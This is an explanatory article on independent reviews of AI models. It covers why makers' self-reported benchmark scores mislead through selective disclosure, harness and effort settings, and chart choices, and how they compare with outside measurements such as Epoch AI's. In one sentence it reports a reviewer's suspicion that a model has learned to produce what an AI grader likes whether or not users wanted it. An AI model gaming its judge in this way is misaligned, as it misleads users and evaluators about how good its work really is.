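# Independent Reviews of AI Models: Why Makers Cannot Credibly Grade Themselves and What Outside Reviewers Add

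## What is an independent review of an AI model, and who produces one?

An independent review of an AI model is a published verdict on the model by someone other than its maker. Most of the models reviewed are large language models, which are programs that write text and code on request and now carry out long jobs with little supervision. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the strongest models, sell access to them and publish their own test results. Outsiders who also publish results include professional testers, academics, bloggers, and companies that build products such as email assistants and coding tools, usually on models made by someone else.

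Dan Shipper, who runs a product company called Every, thinks its reviews of AI models may outlast much of what else it sells. In Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief* (August 2026), the journalist Casey Newton asked him where the durable value lies in a business like his, when a model maker can turn a year of his work into a feature of its own. Shipper said he had no answer, but he argued that Every can tell people which models are good and makers can't, because nobody trusts a company that makes models to report "where they objectively sit." He thinks this leaves Every well placed as an "arbiter" between the makers, and that better models won't change that.

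Shipper also compared the makers to oven makers, who can build an oven without knowing how to make a soufflé. Every's job, he said, is to find out what is worth cooking in it. The trust argument concerns the maker's interest in the result, but the oven comparison applies even to a perfectly honest maker, who could report every score accurately and still have little idea whether the model is any use for clearing an editor's inbox. Shipper raised an objection to his own comparison, which is that oven makers sometimes decide to make a soufflé too.

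Shipper and Nathan Baschez founded Every in 2020 as a bundle of business newsletters. The company now has about 30 people, who publish a daily newsletter and sell software for email (Cora), writing (Spiral), dictation (Monologue) and organizing files (Sparkle). One subscription covers all of it, at $20 a month according to Platformer and at $30 a month or $288 a year on Every's own sign-up page. Every also sells courses, consulting and training, and it recently raised $17.5 million from investors. It calls its model reviews Vibe Checks, a term that also fits the whole genre, in which people try a model on their own work and judge it by their own standards.

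### Release day

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims better coding and reasoning, faster output, and a lower price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written (a token is a word or a piece of one). It also includes a table of scores. Less than an hour later, Carl Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, counted 15 lines in that table and found one of the two versions ahead on 13. Franzen also noticed that several lines had no score for Google's rival model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and that Anthropic had picked the glowing customer accounts. Scores that a maker publishes for its own model are called self-reported scores.

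The next kind of review comes from early testers. Makers give chosen outsiders access to a model before its public release so that they can publish a review on release day. Seven of Every's staff used Fable 5, the June 2026 predecessor of Fable 5.2, for about a week before they published *Claude Fable 5 Is the Best Coding Model in the World*. Every concluded that Fable 5.2 can work unattended overnight and produce professional-grade software, but that the staff had to change how they work to get the most out of it.

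Some independent reviewers put many models through the same tests. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gave the model 65 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, and ranked it first of 74. It also reported an average price of $26.54 per task and an average time of 44 minutes, compared with a median of about 13 minutes for comparable models. A week after the release, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) advised readers in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that for most purposes it was no better than Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5.

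Independent reviewers can test a model before or after its public release. Artificial Analysis had tested Fable 5 before its launch, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Simon Willison had no early access and wrote *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* (2026) after about five and a half hours with the public version.

### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare models. MMLU-Pro, a popular one, includes a question about the mean cranial capacity of *Homo erectus*, with ten possible answers. In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, on One Useful Thing, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick writes that he has "no idea" what a correct answer tells anyone, though he thinks benchmarks taken together track some real underlying ability. Newer benchmarks also resemble paid work more closely. FrontierCode 2.0, from the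 coding company Cognition, tests whether a change to a program is good enough to merge into a real project.

Every model is tested through a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and limits. Anthropic reported that earlier Claude models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even when a harness gave them extra tools, while Fable 5 finished the game from screenshots alone. The choice of harness can greatly change a published score. Willison pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% with the default one. OpenAI's harness preserved the model's reasoning between requests, so the model could reuse earlier work, and it cost less to run ($19,000 against $26,000). Both scores are accurate, but they measure the model under different conditions, and anyone publishing a table with one score per model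 has to choose between them.

Makers also let the user choose an effort setting, which limits how much computation the model can use to think before it answers. Higher settings usually cost more and produce better answers, though the answers don't always improve. Franzen found in Anthropic's documents that Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 a task on FrontierCode 2.0 at the High setting. At Max, it cost $44.70 a task and scored lower than at the cheaper Xhigh setting. In the launch table's comparison on that benchmark, Fable ran at Xhigh and Google's Carbon ran at Medium.

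Testers can easily mark multiple-choice questions with an answer key, but for open-ended work such as a business memo, they need a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points. A rubric for meeting minutes might give one point for stating the decision and another for naming the person who has to act on it. These lists get long. *CL-bench Life* (Tencent's Hunyuan Team and Fudan University, 2026) has 5,348 criteria for 405 tasks built on everyday material such as group conversations, or about 13 per task.

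Someone must then grade the answers. For GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, human experts graded answers without knowing which came from a machine, and One Useful Thing reports that this took over an hour per question. A model judge, meaning an AI model that grades the output of AI models, is far cheaper, but a model may get good at scoring well with the judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects this of OpenAI's latest flagship, which he finds very good at producing what an AI grader will like, whether or not the user wanted it. The grading method can also change which model wins. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 met the written requirements more often than Opus 5.5, but Opus scored slightly higher, 1,800 to 1,785, when a judge compared their work head to head.

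The remaining problem is that models train on text from the internet, where many benchmarks are published. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, and it can happen without bad intent. Mollick's essay prints both the *Homo erectus* question and its answer (just under 1,000 cubic centimeters), so any model trained on the essay has both in its training data. The usual remedy is private tasks, which the tester never publishes, but then outsiders can't inspect the questions and must take the tester's word that they are sensible.

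In a formal evaluation, testers fix the tasks, conditions and scoring in advance so that others could repeat it, whereas in a vibe check they fix hardly any of these. Mollick enjoys vibe checks and asks every image model for an otter on a plane, but he warns that a model answers differently each time and that comparing models on single tries is unfair.

### The graders, and what they sell

Makers sell models, and everything they publish about a model's quality is also advertising for it.

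Companies whose products run on AI models have to find out which model works, whether or not they publish the results. One such company, Every, publishes its findings as reviews. Another, Cognition, turned its own standard for acceptable code into a benchmark.

Measurement firms test models as a business. Artificial Analysis condenses many tests into an index, Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare two anonymous answers, and Vals AI runs both public and private benchmarks. Scoring models also takes judgment. For example, Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the firms had to decide whether to count that model's answers in Fable 5's score. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis counted them, and they came up on roughly 8% of tasks. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one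 that treated every refusal as a failure.

Nonprofits such as Epoch AI and METR get most of their funding from grants and donations. Epoch AI tracks how fast models improve, and METR studies how much models can do on their own and what dangers follow.

Individual writers sell newsletter subscriptions or nothing, and rely on their reputations. Willison, a programmer, asks every new model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. Mollick invents writing exercises and has models build video games.

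These groups use one another's work. Cognition wrote FrontierCode 2.0, Anthropic published Fable's score of 49.1% on it in a launch table, and Artificial Analysis includes the same test in its index. OpenAI put praise from Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, the group behind ARC-AGI-3, on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that METR's report on Mythos 5.2 has a section in Anthropic's system card, the long technical document that accompanies a model. So for any result, it helps to ask who wrote the tasks, who ran the model and who decided to publish. Even an outsider who did all three may have needed the maker's permission to start before release day.

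### Three claims in one

Shipper's remark packs together three claims, and evidence can bear on each separately.

People give some credit to the scores that makers report for their own models. Within an hour of the Fable 5.2 announcement, and with little but Anthropic's own figures to go on, Franzen called the results "nothing short of impressive," even as he listed the gaps in the table. How much credit such scores deserve depends on how well they hold up when somebody else runs the tests.

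Shipper also claims that people can believe outside reviewers, but this doesn't follow from the claim that makers can't be arbiters. Artificial Analysis or METR could fill the role of arbiter as well as Every could. Every builds its products on the models it reviews and gets early access from the companies that make them, so it has interests of its own.

The last is that a reviewer's verdict gives buyers information that scores leave out. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026 gives Shipper some support. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, describes the day of the release. Artificial Analysis ranked the model second overall with 62 points, at about $4 a task. But eight minutes after launch, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer had already called it basically unusable, so he had either had early access or done almost no testing. Mollick,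 usually patient with new models, found it unstable and strange. Every's staff found it efficient at bounded tasks but lacking judgment on the work they most wanted help with.

Shumer's eight minutes are weak evidence on their own. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in his launch message, which Mowshowitz quotes, that the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with." A defect that both the seller and the critics acknowledge is probably real, and a second-place score did not reveal it. It is harder to say whether knowing about the defect helped buyers choose better. Someone with many small, well-specified jobs could have read those reviews and passed over a model that cost about a seventh as much per task as Fable 5.2.

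## Why is a maker's verdict on its own model hard to believe?

A maker's favorable announcement is evidence that its model is good only if the maker would have been less likely to publish the same announcement about a mediocre model. If the maker would have found something favorable to publish either way, readers learn almost nothing from the announcement, even when every score in it is correct.

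Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one furnace has the lowest lifetime cost. Every figure on the chart may be correct, but a sensible customer will still wonder which furnaces the salesman left off. Two economic theories of this situation, both developed in the early 1980s, reach opposite conclusions about how much the customer can learn, mainly because they make different assumptions about whether the seller can lie.

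### Cheap talk

Suppose first that the seller can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. Economists call this cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled an informed sender and a receiver who must act on the sender's message, where the two want somewhat different things. They found that the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. The closer the two parties' interests, the more the receiver can learn from the message.

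In an invented example, a model's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and its maker wants readers to overrate it by 10 points. The maker can't credibly announce an exact number, because readers would expect it to add 10 points and would subtract them. But it can credibly say "weak" or "strong" if readers take "weak" to mean below 30 and "strong" to mean above 30. Readers will then guess 15 or 65, the midpoints of the two bands. A maker whose model is at exactly 30 wants them to guess 40, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't care which word it uses. Makers below 30 prefer to say "weak" and makers above 30 prefer to say "strong," so both words are honest. If makers instead want 25 extra points, the lower band shrinks to nothing and every maker says "strong," so readers learn nothing from the word.

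A maker releasing a model usually wants people to think as highly of it as possible, so readers can ignore the praise in the launch post. Benchmark scores are different because someone else can, in principle, rerun the test.

### Silence as bad news

The more hopeful theory assumes that a seller can keep quiet but can't lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples and know that the seller has counted what's inside. If the label reads "at least six apples," buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the box has no label, they should assume it is empty. The seller can't gain by being vague and might as well print the true number.

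Economists call this argument unraveling. With AI models, the maker with the best score on a well-known test would publish it. Readers would then know that every silent maker had a lower score, so the maker with the next best score would publish too, to keep readers from assuming its score is worse than it is. This would continue down to the worst model, whose maker gains nothing by hiding its score. If AI makers behaved this way, buyers could rely on makers' own scores, and Shipper would be wrong about who can be an arbiter.

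In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analyzes a case closer to a launch table. A salesman has N pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, the salesman does best to disclose everything. If the buyer can absorb only k of the N results, the salesman shows the k best, and the buyer assumes that every hidden result is no better than the worst one shown. Even a hand-picked table is informative to a buyer who reasons this way. If a maker reports four leads over a rival and the smallest is two points, the reader should assume that its model leads by at most two points on everything else.

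This works only if the buyer knows how many results there are. Milgrom mentioned the case where the buyer doesn't know but left it unexplored. Buyers of AI models usually don't know how many results there are.

### Why AI makers can stay silent

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the basic unraveling result, including that products differ along a single, well-defined dimension of quality and that buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. Several of these assumptions do not hold for AI models.

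No single measure captures how good a model is. A model may be excellent at code and dull at prose, and there are many tests of both. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered published results on 635 benchmarks. Nobody expects a maker to report results on all of them, so readers can't fault it for leaving out any particular one.

Readers also can't tell why a result is missing. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, which compares Indian models with foreign ones, Agarwal and Jain (2026) write that a blank could mean that the maker never ran the test, ran it but withheld the result, or left it out for strategic reasons, or that the test didn't apply. According to *Certification Design with Common Values*, the economist Dye showed in 1985 that when some sellers don't know the quality of their goods, sellers of poor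 goods can keep quiet and pass for uninformed. Similarly, a maker that disliked its score can pass for one that never ran the test.

Checking is also expensive. Grossman limited his argument to claims that a third party can verify for almost nothing, such as the weight of a diamond. He excluded claims like a doctor's "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world," because nobody knows what "best" means there. A benchmark score is more precise, but at the average price per task that Artificial Analysis reported for Fable 5.2, running a thousand tasks would cost about $26,500. The checker also needs to know the original settings. Where a maker and an outsider had both reported results, Reuel and colleagues found that makers had given 0.0% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test and outsiders had given 16.6%. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported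 any result.

Finally, people interpret silence too generously, even when the inference is easy. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested unraveling in a laboratory game without the complications above. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or skip. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a closer guess, and the first player earned more for a higher one. In theory, anyone who sees a skip should guess 1, but many players guessed far above the average hidden number, so hiding raised the first player's earnings. This persisted over 45 rounds, although everyone played both roles and so knew why a player would skip.

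Jin and colleagues also tried some remedies. Telling the guessers the average of the disclosed numbers made no difference, but telling them how often players had disclosed each number helped, and the players with the secret numbers then disclosed more. The equivalent for AI models would be a record of how often makers publish good results and how often they publish bad ones, and only the makers could supply it.

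### Ten benchmarks and a coin

Suppose two makers, A and B, have equally good models, and a fair coin decides which model comes out ahead on each of ten benchmarks. Maker A publishes a table with only four of the benchmarks and wants to lead in all four.

If maker A's model leads on at least four of the ten benchmarks, A can publish an accurate table in which it beats an equally good rival on every line. When a coin flip decides each benchmark, this happens in 848 of the 1,024 possible outcomes, or 83%, and maker B has the same chance. In 672 outcomes, or 66%, A leads on four, five or six benchmarks, which leaves B at least four of its own. Both makers can then publish accurate tables on the same day, each showing its own model ahead on every line.

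Real benchmarks are less independent than coin flips, because a model that does well on one coding test will probably do well on the next. If all ten results always went the same way, A's chance would fall to 50%. But makers can choose from far more than ten tests, and with twenty independent ones, the chance of finding four leads is above 99.8%.

Near ties at the top are also realistic. *Position* (Oh, 2026) examined ten public leaderboards to see whether the model with the better average was better in the ways people assume. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the leading model failed at least one of three checks: that its lead was large compared with the variation between tasks, that it won on more than 60% of tasks, and that its lead survived the removal of a few datasets. On a leaderboard for MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, these failures were most common among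 the top ten models.

Researchers have also used real data to measure the effect of picking tests, though for forecasting methods rather than language models. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets and examined what someone could claim by choosing which datasets to report. They found that most studies report four datasets. Someone who chose which four to report could present 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as one of the top three. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a mock improvement to a standard way of comparing data series, made by discarding the first quarter of every series. The change made results worse overall, but the researchers found twenty datasets where it helped, and on those alone it looked like a real advance.

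Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives a measure of what A's table is worth. Take a reader who thinks it equally likely that A's model is better than B's and that the two are equal. Say that a favorable table appears with probability 0.95 if A's model is better and 0.83 if it is only equal. The 0.83 comes from the coin flips, and 0.95 is roughly right for a better model that leads on each benchmark with probability 0.6. All of these inputs are illustrative. After seeing the table, the reader should believe that A's model is better with probability

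(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.83) ≈ 0.53.

So four wins out of four raise the reader's confidence that the model is better from 50% to about 53%. If no favorable table appears, that confidence should drop to about 23%, because the maker of a better model would rarely lack one. The unraveling argument partly holds here, since a maker has to publish something to avoid looking bad, but publishing gains it hardly anything.

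A reviewer who publishes whatever the result can be fairly unreliable and still give the reader useful evidence. If this reviewer calls A's model the best with probability 0.8 when it is better, and with probability 0.3 when it is only equal, a favorable verdict raises the reader's probability that A's model is better from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. The reviewer's errors do less damage than the maker's selection, because a favorable verdict is still much rarer when the model is only equal.

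The advantage disappears if the maker can choose among reviewers. A launch page might quote one reviewer who liked the model, out of five who are equally unreliable and make their mistakes independently. Even if the model is only equally good, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the five will like it, so the quotation raises the reader's confidence that the model is better only to about 55%. This is a good reason to discount the customer accounts that Franzen noticed in Anthropic's announcement, however sincere the customers were.

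A maker could make its table more persuasive by naming the four tests before running them. An equally good model would win all four about 6% of the time, and the better model about 13%, so four wins would leave the reader about 67% confident that the model is better. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends something similar for tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that makers state publicly, in advance, what kind of results would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected, though they could revise that view later.

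### How a maker can flatter its model with true numbers

Choosing the tests is only the most obvious decision a maker makes. According to *GardenBench* (2026), makers usually run a set of specialized benchmarks when they release a model and use the results to show its strengths. They can also leave weaker results unpublished.

The maker also chooses which models to compare with its own. It can pick its previous model or a competitor's older one, or it can leave cells in the comparison table blank, as Anthropic did for several of Gemini 4 Carbon's scores. Roque and colleagues list small sets of comparison models, often unfairly tuned, among the common weaknesses of forecasting research.

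Effort settings can also differ, as in one line of Anthropic's table, where the setting was higher for Fable 5.2 than for Carbon. Comparing models at equal cost and comparing each at its best are both defensible, but they may produce different winners. The harness matters at least as much, as OpenAI's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. A maker knows its own model well and can build a harness to suit it, while running everyone else's in the default one.

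The number of attempts can change a score just as much. A model that solves each task half the time scores 50% if it gets one try. If the tester gives it four independent tries and counts any success, it scores 94%. A maker can also run the whole benchmark several times and publish only the best run, or submit several private versions of a model to a public leaderboard and reveal only the highest scorer.

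Finally, whoever draws the chart can make a small difference look large. Scores of 92 and 90 make nearly identical bars on an axis that starts at zero, but if the axis starts at 88, the first bar is twice as tall as the second.

Because these choices combine, a maker with ten benchmarks, three effort settings and two harnesses has 60 true numbers for its own model before it considers any rival. It may choose among them in good faith, since somebody has to pick a harness. But as *The UCR Time Series Archive* points out about datasets, an outsider has practically no way of knowing whether the researchers chose before or after seeing the results.

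*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results Meta published for its Llama 4 models in 2025 "were fudged a little bit." He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, each score could be accurate for the model tested, even though no single model had achieved them all.

### The case for trusting makers

Makers have several reasons to be honest, and "nobody trusts them" is too strong.

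The classic treatment of how reputation gives sellers a reason to keep quality high is Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). Rasmusen's *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (1989) explains that in their model, sellers expect future prices to exceed their costs and don't want to lose those profits. AI makers sell to the same customers month after month, so the argument applies to them. They also act as if they expect customers to discover problems. Shipper told Platformer that makers ask Every for its opinion before it publishes anything, because they would rather hear about a problem from Every than from a crowd of users.

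Reputation should therefore deter a maker from passing off a bad model as a great one, but it does much less to deter modest exaggeration. Dranove and Jin note that even experienced buyers may struggle to trace a failure to a defect in the product, giving the example of a car owner with worn brakes. Someone whose AI agent botches a job has the same difficulty, since the cause could be the model, the harness or their own instructions.

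False-advertising law gives readers another reason to put some trust in published scores. A maker that invents a score to sell a product is making a false statement that can be checked, and it risks being held liable. But Grossman separates laws against lying from laws that require disclosure, and by his definition a seller who says nothing is telling the truth, as is one who describes a one-ounce diamond as weighing at least half an ounce. A ban on false statements leaves a maker free to choose its tests, though a sufficiently misleading chart might still be illegal.

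A warranty would be more credible, because the seller would pay if the product disappointed. Grossman shows that a guarantee against breakdown can replace a description of quality that is too hard to verify. But both sides must be able to observe the failure easily, and it is harder to establish that a business memo is mediocre than that a car won't start.

Customers can also test a model themselves, which is probably the strongest point in the makers' favor. Trying a model on a few real tasks costs little, and a company that keeps a set of its own past jobs to test with doesn't have to rely on anyone's published results. Jin and colleagues found that their players became better at interpreting silence when they learned the true number after every round, and people who use a model daily get similar feedback. But they get it only on their own work and only for the models they try. A few trials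 also won't reveal a failure that happens once in 500 jobs. Large customers can afford more thorough testing, but someone choosing a $20 subscription probably won't do it.

Makers do publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic's launch table included two rows that it didn't win, and the company disclosed a case in which paying for more effort lowered Fable 5.2's score. These results are easier to believe than the wins, since a maker has little reason to invent them. They may also lend some credibility to the rest of the table. But a maker that understands this can concede a couple of rows it doesn't much care about, and readers still can't tell from those rows how the model did on tests left out of the table.

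A maker that publishes low scores can also look worse than one that publishes none. Agarwal and Jain looked for public results from the 12 organizations that India's government supports to build AI models. Only one, Sarvam AI, had published scores across several kinds of ability. It scored 11.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, while the best model in their survey scored 64.7. Under the unraveling argument, readers would assume that the organizations with no scores had done even worse. Agarwal and Jain rightly decline to assume that, because some of them may have good models that nobody has tested in public, but this leaves Sarvam as the one with an embarrassing public score.

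## How far do makers' published scores depart from independent measurements?

Outsiders who repeat a maker's test usually get a score similar to the published one, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI checked this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-choice science questions at graduate level. For each of eight makers, it took the strongest model released between 2023 and 2025 that it had tested itself, and compared the maker's published score with its own result.

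| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
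| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so its row uses a figure from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

Epoch AI ran a z-test, dividing each difference by the standard error of its own score, which is a rough measure of how far that score may be off by chance. A result above about 2 would have counted as significant. The largest was 1, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 32% of the time. There was also no sign that makers had raised their scores with the easy trick of letting the model answer each question many times and submitting its most common answer.

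Six of the seven scores that makers reported themselves are higher than Epoch's, and on average the seven are 1.1 points higher. If the seven errors are independent, the standard error of that average is about 1.0, so this difference is also within noise. But these standard errors are about as large as what chance in the choice of 198 questions would produce, and the makers and Epoch used the same questions, so much of that chance variation should cancel out. A real advantage of about a point is therefore possible. It would hardly be evidence of wrongdoing, since a maker knows which settings suit its model.

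The comparison could not have caught a modest exaggeration. It would have flagged Google's score for Gemini 2.5 Pro only if that score had been more than five points above Epoch's. It also covers only one model per maker and one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, which is among the easiest to repeat because the tester needs only the questions, the answers and a short instruction to the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* shows that four widely used testing programs each word this instruction differently. When Epoch tried different wordings and settings on OpenAI's gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. Agreement on GPQA Diamond doesn't guarantee agreement on other benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, Epoch measured a much lower score for OpenAI's o3 than OpenAI had announced.

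### Do models do better on the tests their makers report?

A maker can publish accurate scores that still mislead, because it trained the model with those particular tests in mind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for signs of this with a method that puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. It assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b is

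σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

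The researchers called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight large makers had publicly reported a score on it. They then estimated each model's capability twice, once from nine of these benchmarks and once from ten that none of the makers had reported. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally hard. If makers train for the tests they report, their models should look more capable on the first group, and they did, by 0.12 units on average. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks into two groups at random and measured the difference each time. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark they used to anchor the scale, so the difference was not statistically significant.

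An advantage of 0.12 units is small compared with the pace of progress, equal to about two and a half months at 0.55 units a year. But the ten best models in the study were all within about 0.2 units of one another, and GPT-5 led OpenAI's earlier o3 by only 0.14, so an advantage of that size could reorder the top of the table if only some makers had it. The study's 19 benchmarks are too few to distinguish such an effect from no effect.

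The definition of "optimized-for" is also crude. It includes any benchmark that a single maker mentioned even once, and it would miss any test that makers trained for but never mentioned. Both flaws would make a real effect harder to see. Google DeepMind also paid for the study and employs two of its five authors, which matters a little because the result favors makers.

### Most scores have no second measurement

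Epoch could compare scores on GPQA Diamond because it had run the test itself, but most published results come from only one source. In Reuel and colleagues' database, only about 900 of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs have a second source. Their paper gives two figures for how often the sources disagree for these pairs, 7.2% and 51.9%, which look contradictory.

In both figures, scores disagree when the highest and lowest differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, or five points on a scale from 0 to 100. But 7.2% is a share of all 900 or so pairings, or about 65 of them, while 51.9% is 94 of the 181 cases where more than one organization had a score on the same metric. The first figure is probably lower because many pairings have several sources but no two scores on the same metric, and these pairings count as agreement. The second is therefore a better guide to what happens when two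 organizations measure the same thing, although 181 cases is a small number and nobody chose them to be representative.

The 51.9% covers any disagreement between organizations, whichever score was higher, so it does not measure how often makers exaggerate. In two of the paper's most striking examples, outside organizations disagree with each other. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, range from 84.7% at LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis. For Meta's Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so these scores may be for two different models.

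Errors of that sort probably account for some of the 94 divergences. When the researchers checked samples of 200 names, their matching software had identified 98.3% of the models correctly, but only 86.7% of the metrics and 77.4% of the benchmarks. The five-point threshold also ignores chance variation, which can be large on a test as short as GPQA Diamond. On MMLU-Pro, where 166 models have results from at least two organizations, only six entries diverged by more than the threshold, so organizations seem able to agree on a multiple-choice test when they are testing the same model.

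Results come from the maker alone most often on agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through a long job using tools. The share is 15.1% there, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. This is unfortunate because agentic scores depend most on the test conditions. Reuel and colleagues also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the model, and found neither for any agentic result in the database.

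They found that makers gave 0.0% of the basic settings, against 16.6% for outsiders, but this covers only two settings, the maximum length of the answer and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Makers do publish other details, such as the number of attempts and the tools available, so the figure makes their reporting look worse than it is. Outsiders also left out most of the basic settings, so readers often can't learn from either side why two scores differ.

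### One gap, traced to its settings

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a real problem in a Python program. The model gets the program and a description of the problem, and has to change the code to fix it. The tester then runs tests that the model hasn't seen, and the model passes the task only if all of them succeed.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a score of 74.9%. Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. The Decoder reproduced a chart of both models' results with three harnesses, in which scores range from about 55% to about 72%. So an outsider using any of these harnesses would have scored GPT-5 at least three points below OpenAI's figure, and roughly 14 points or more below it with the least favorable one.

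The set of tasks explains little of this gap. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 tasks. Even if GPT-5 had failed the other 23, its score on the full set would have been 71.5%, so leaving them out added at most 3.4 points, and probably far less. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines, and excluding them on the benchmark's official leaderboard would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points.

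The interface that connects the tester's software to the model may explain a little more of the gap, since OpenAI reports that its newer interface raises scores on this benchmark by up to 3%. That leaves the harness as the largest known influence. A model may perform poorly with tools unlike the ones it trained on.

In February 2026, Epoch AI rebuilt its harness, improved the test environments, changed the token limits and retested key models. Their scores rose significantly. Some of the earlier gap between Epoch's scores and the makers' was therefore due to Epoch's setup, and anyone who trusted Epoch's earlier scores would have underrated the models.

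It isn't obvious which harness gives the right score, because a standard harness is fairer for comparing models, while the maker's own coding product better shows what customers will get. The same difficulty came up with the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra, which were 37 points apart. MiniMax, another Chinese maker, reports a similar gap on tau-bench, where the model deals with a simulated user. Its model scored 23 points higher through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one, which an outsider testing many models would probably use.

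The computer that runs a test can also affect the score. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's finding that reasonable differences in computing resources can move an agentic score by about two points, and extreme ones by up to six. For example, if the test machine caps a program's memory at the guaranteed minimum, a single spike in memory use can end the attempt, and the model fails for a reason unrelated to its coding. Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leads under three points until they know that the test conditions matched, which would apply to many of the leads in makers' launch tables.

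Outside testers can make much larger errors than these. Epoch AI tested several open models, which anyone can download and run, through different companies that host them. On GPQA Diamond, where Epoch's scores had closely matched the makers', GLM-4.6 scored about 80% through two hosts and below 40% through two others. Some hosts returned error messages, empty answers or answers that broke off early, and Epoch counted errors as wrong answers for this experiment. The effort setting for gpt-oss never reached one host, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch normally fixes such errors before it publishes a score, but a tester in a hurry on release day might not.

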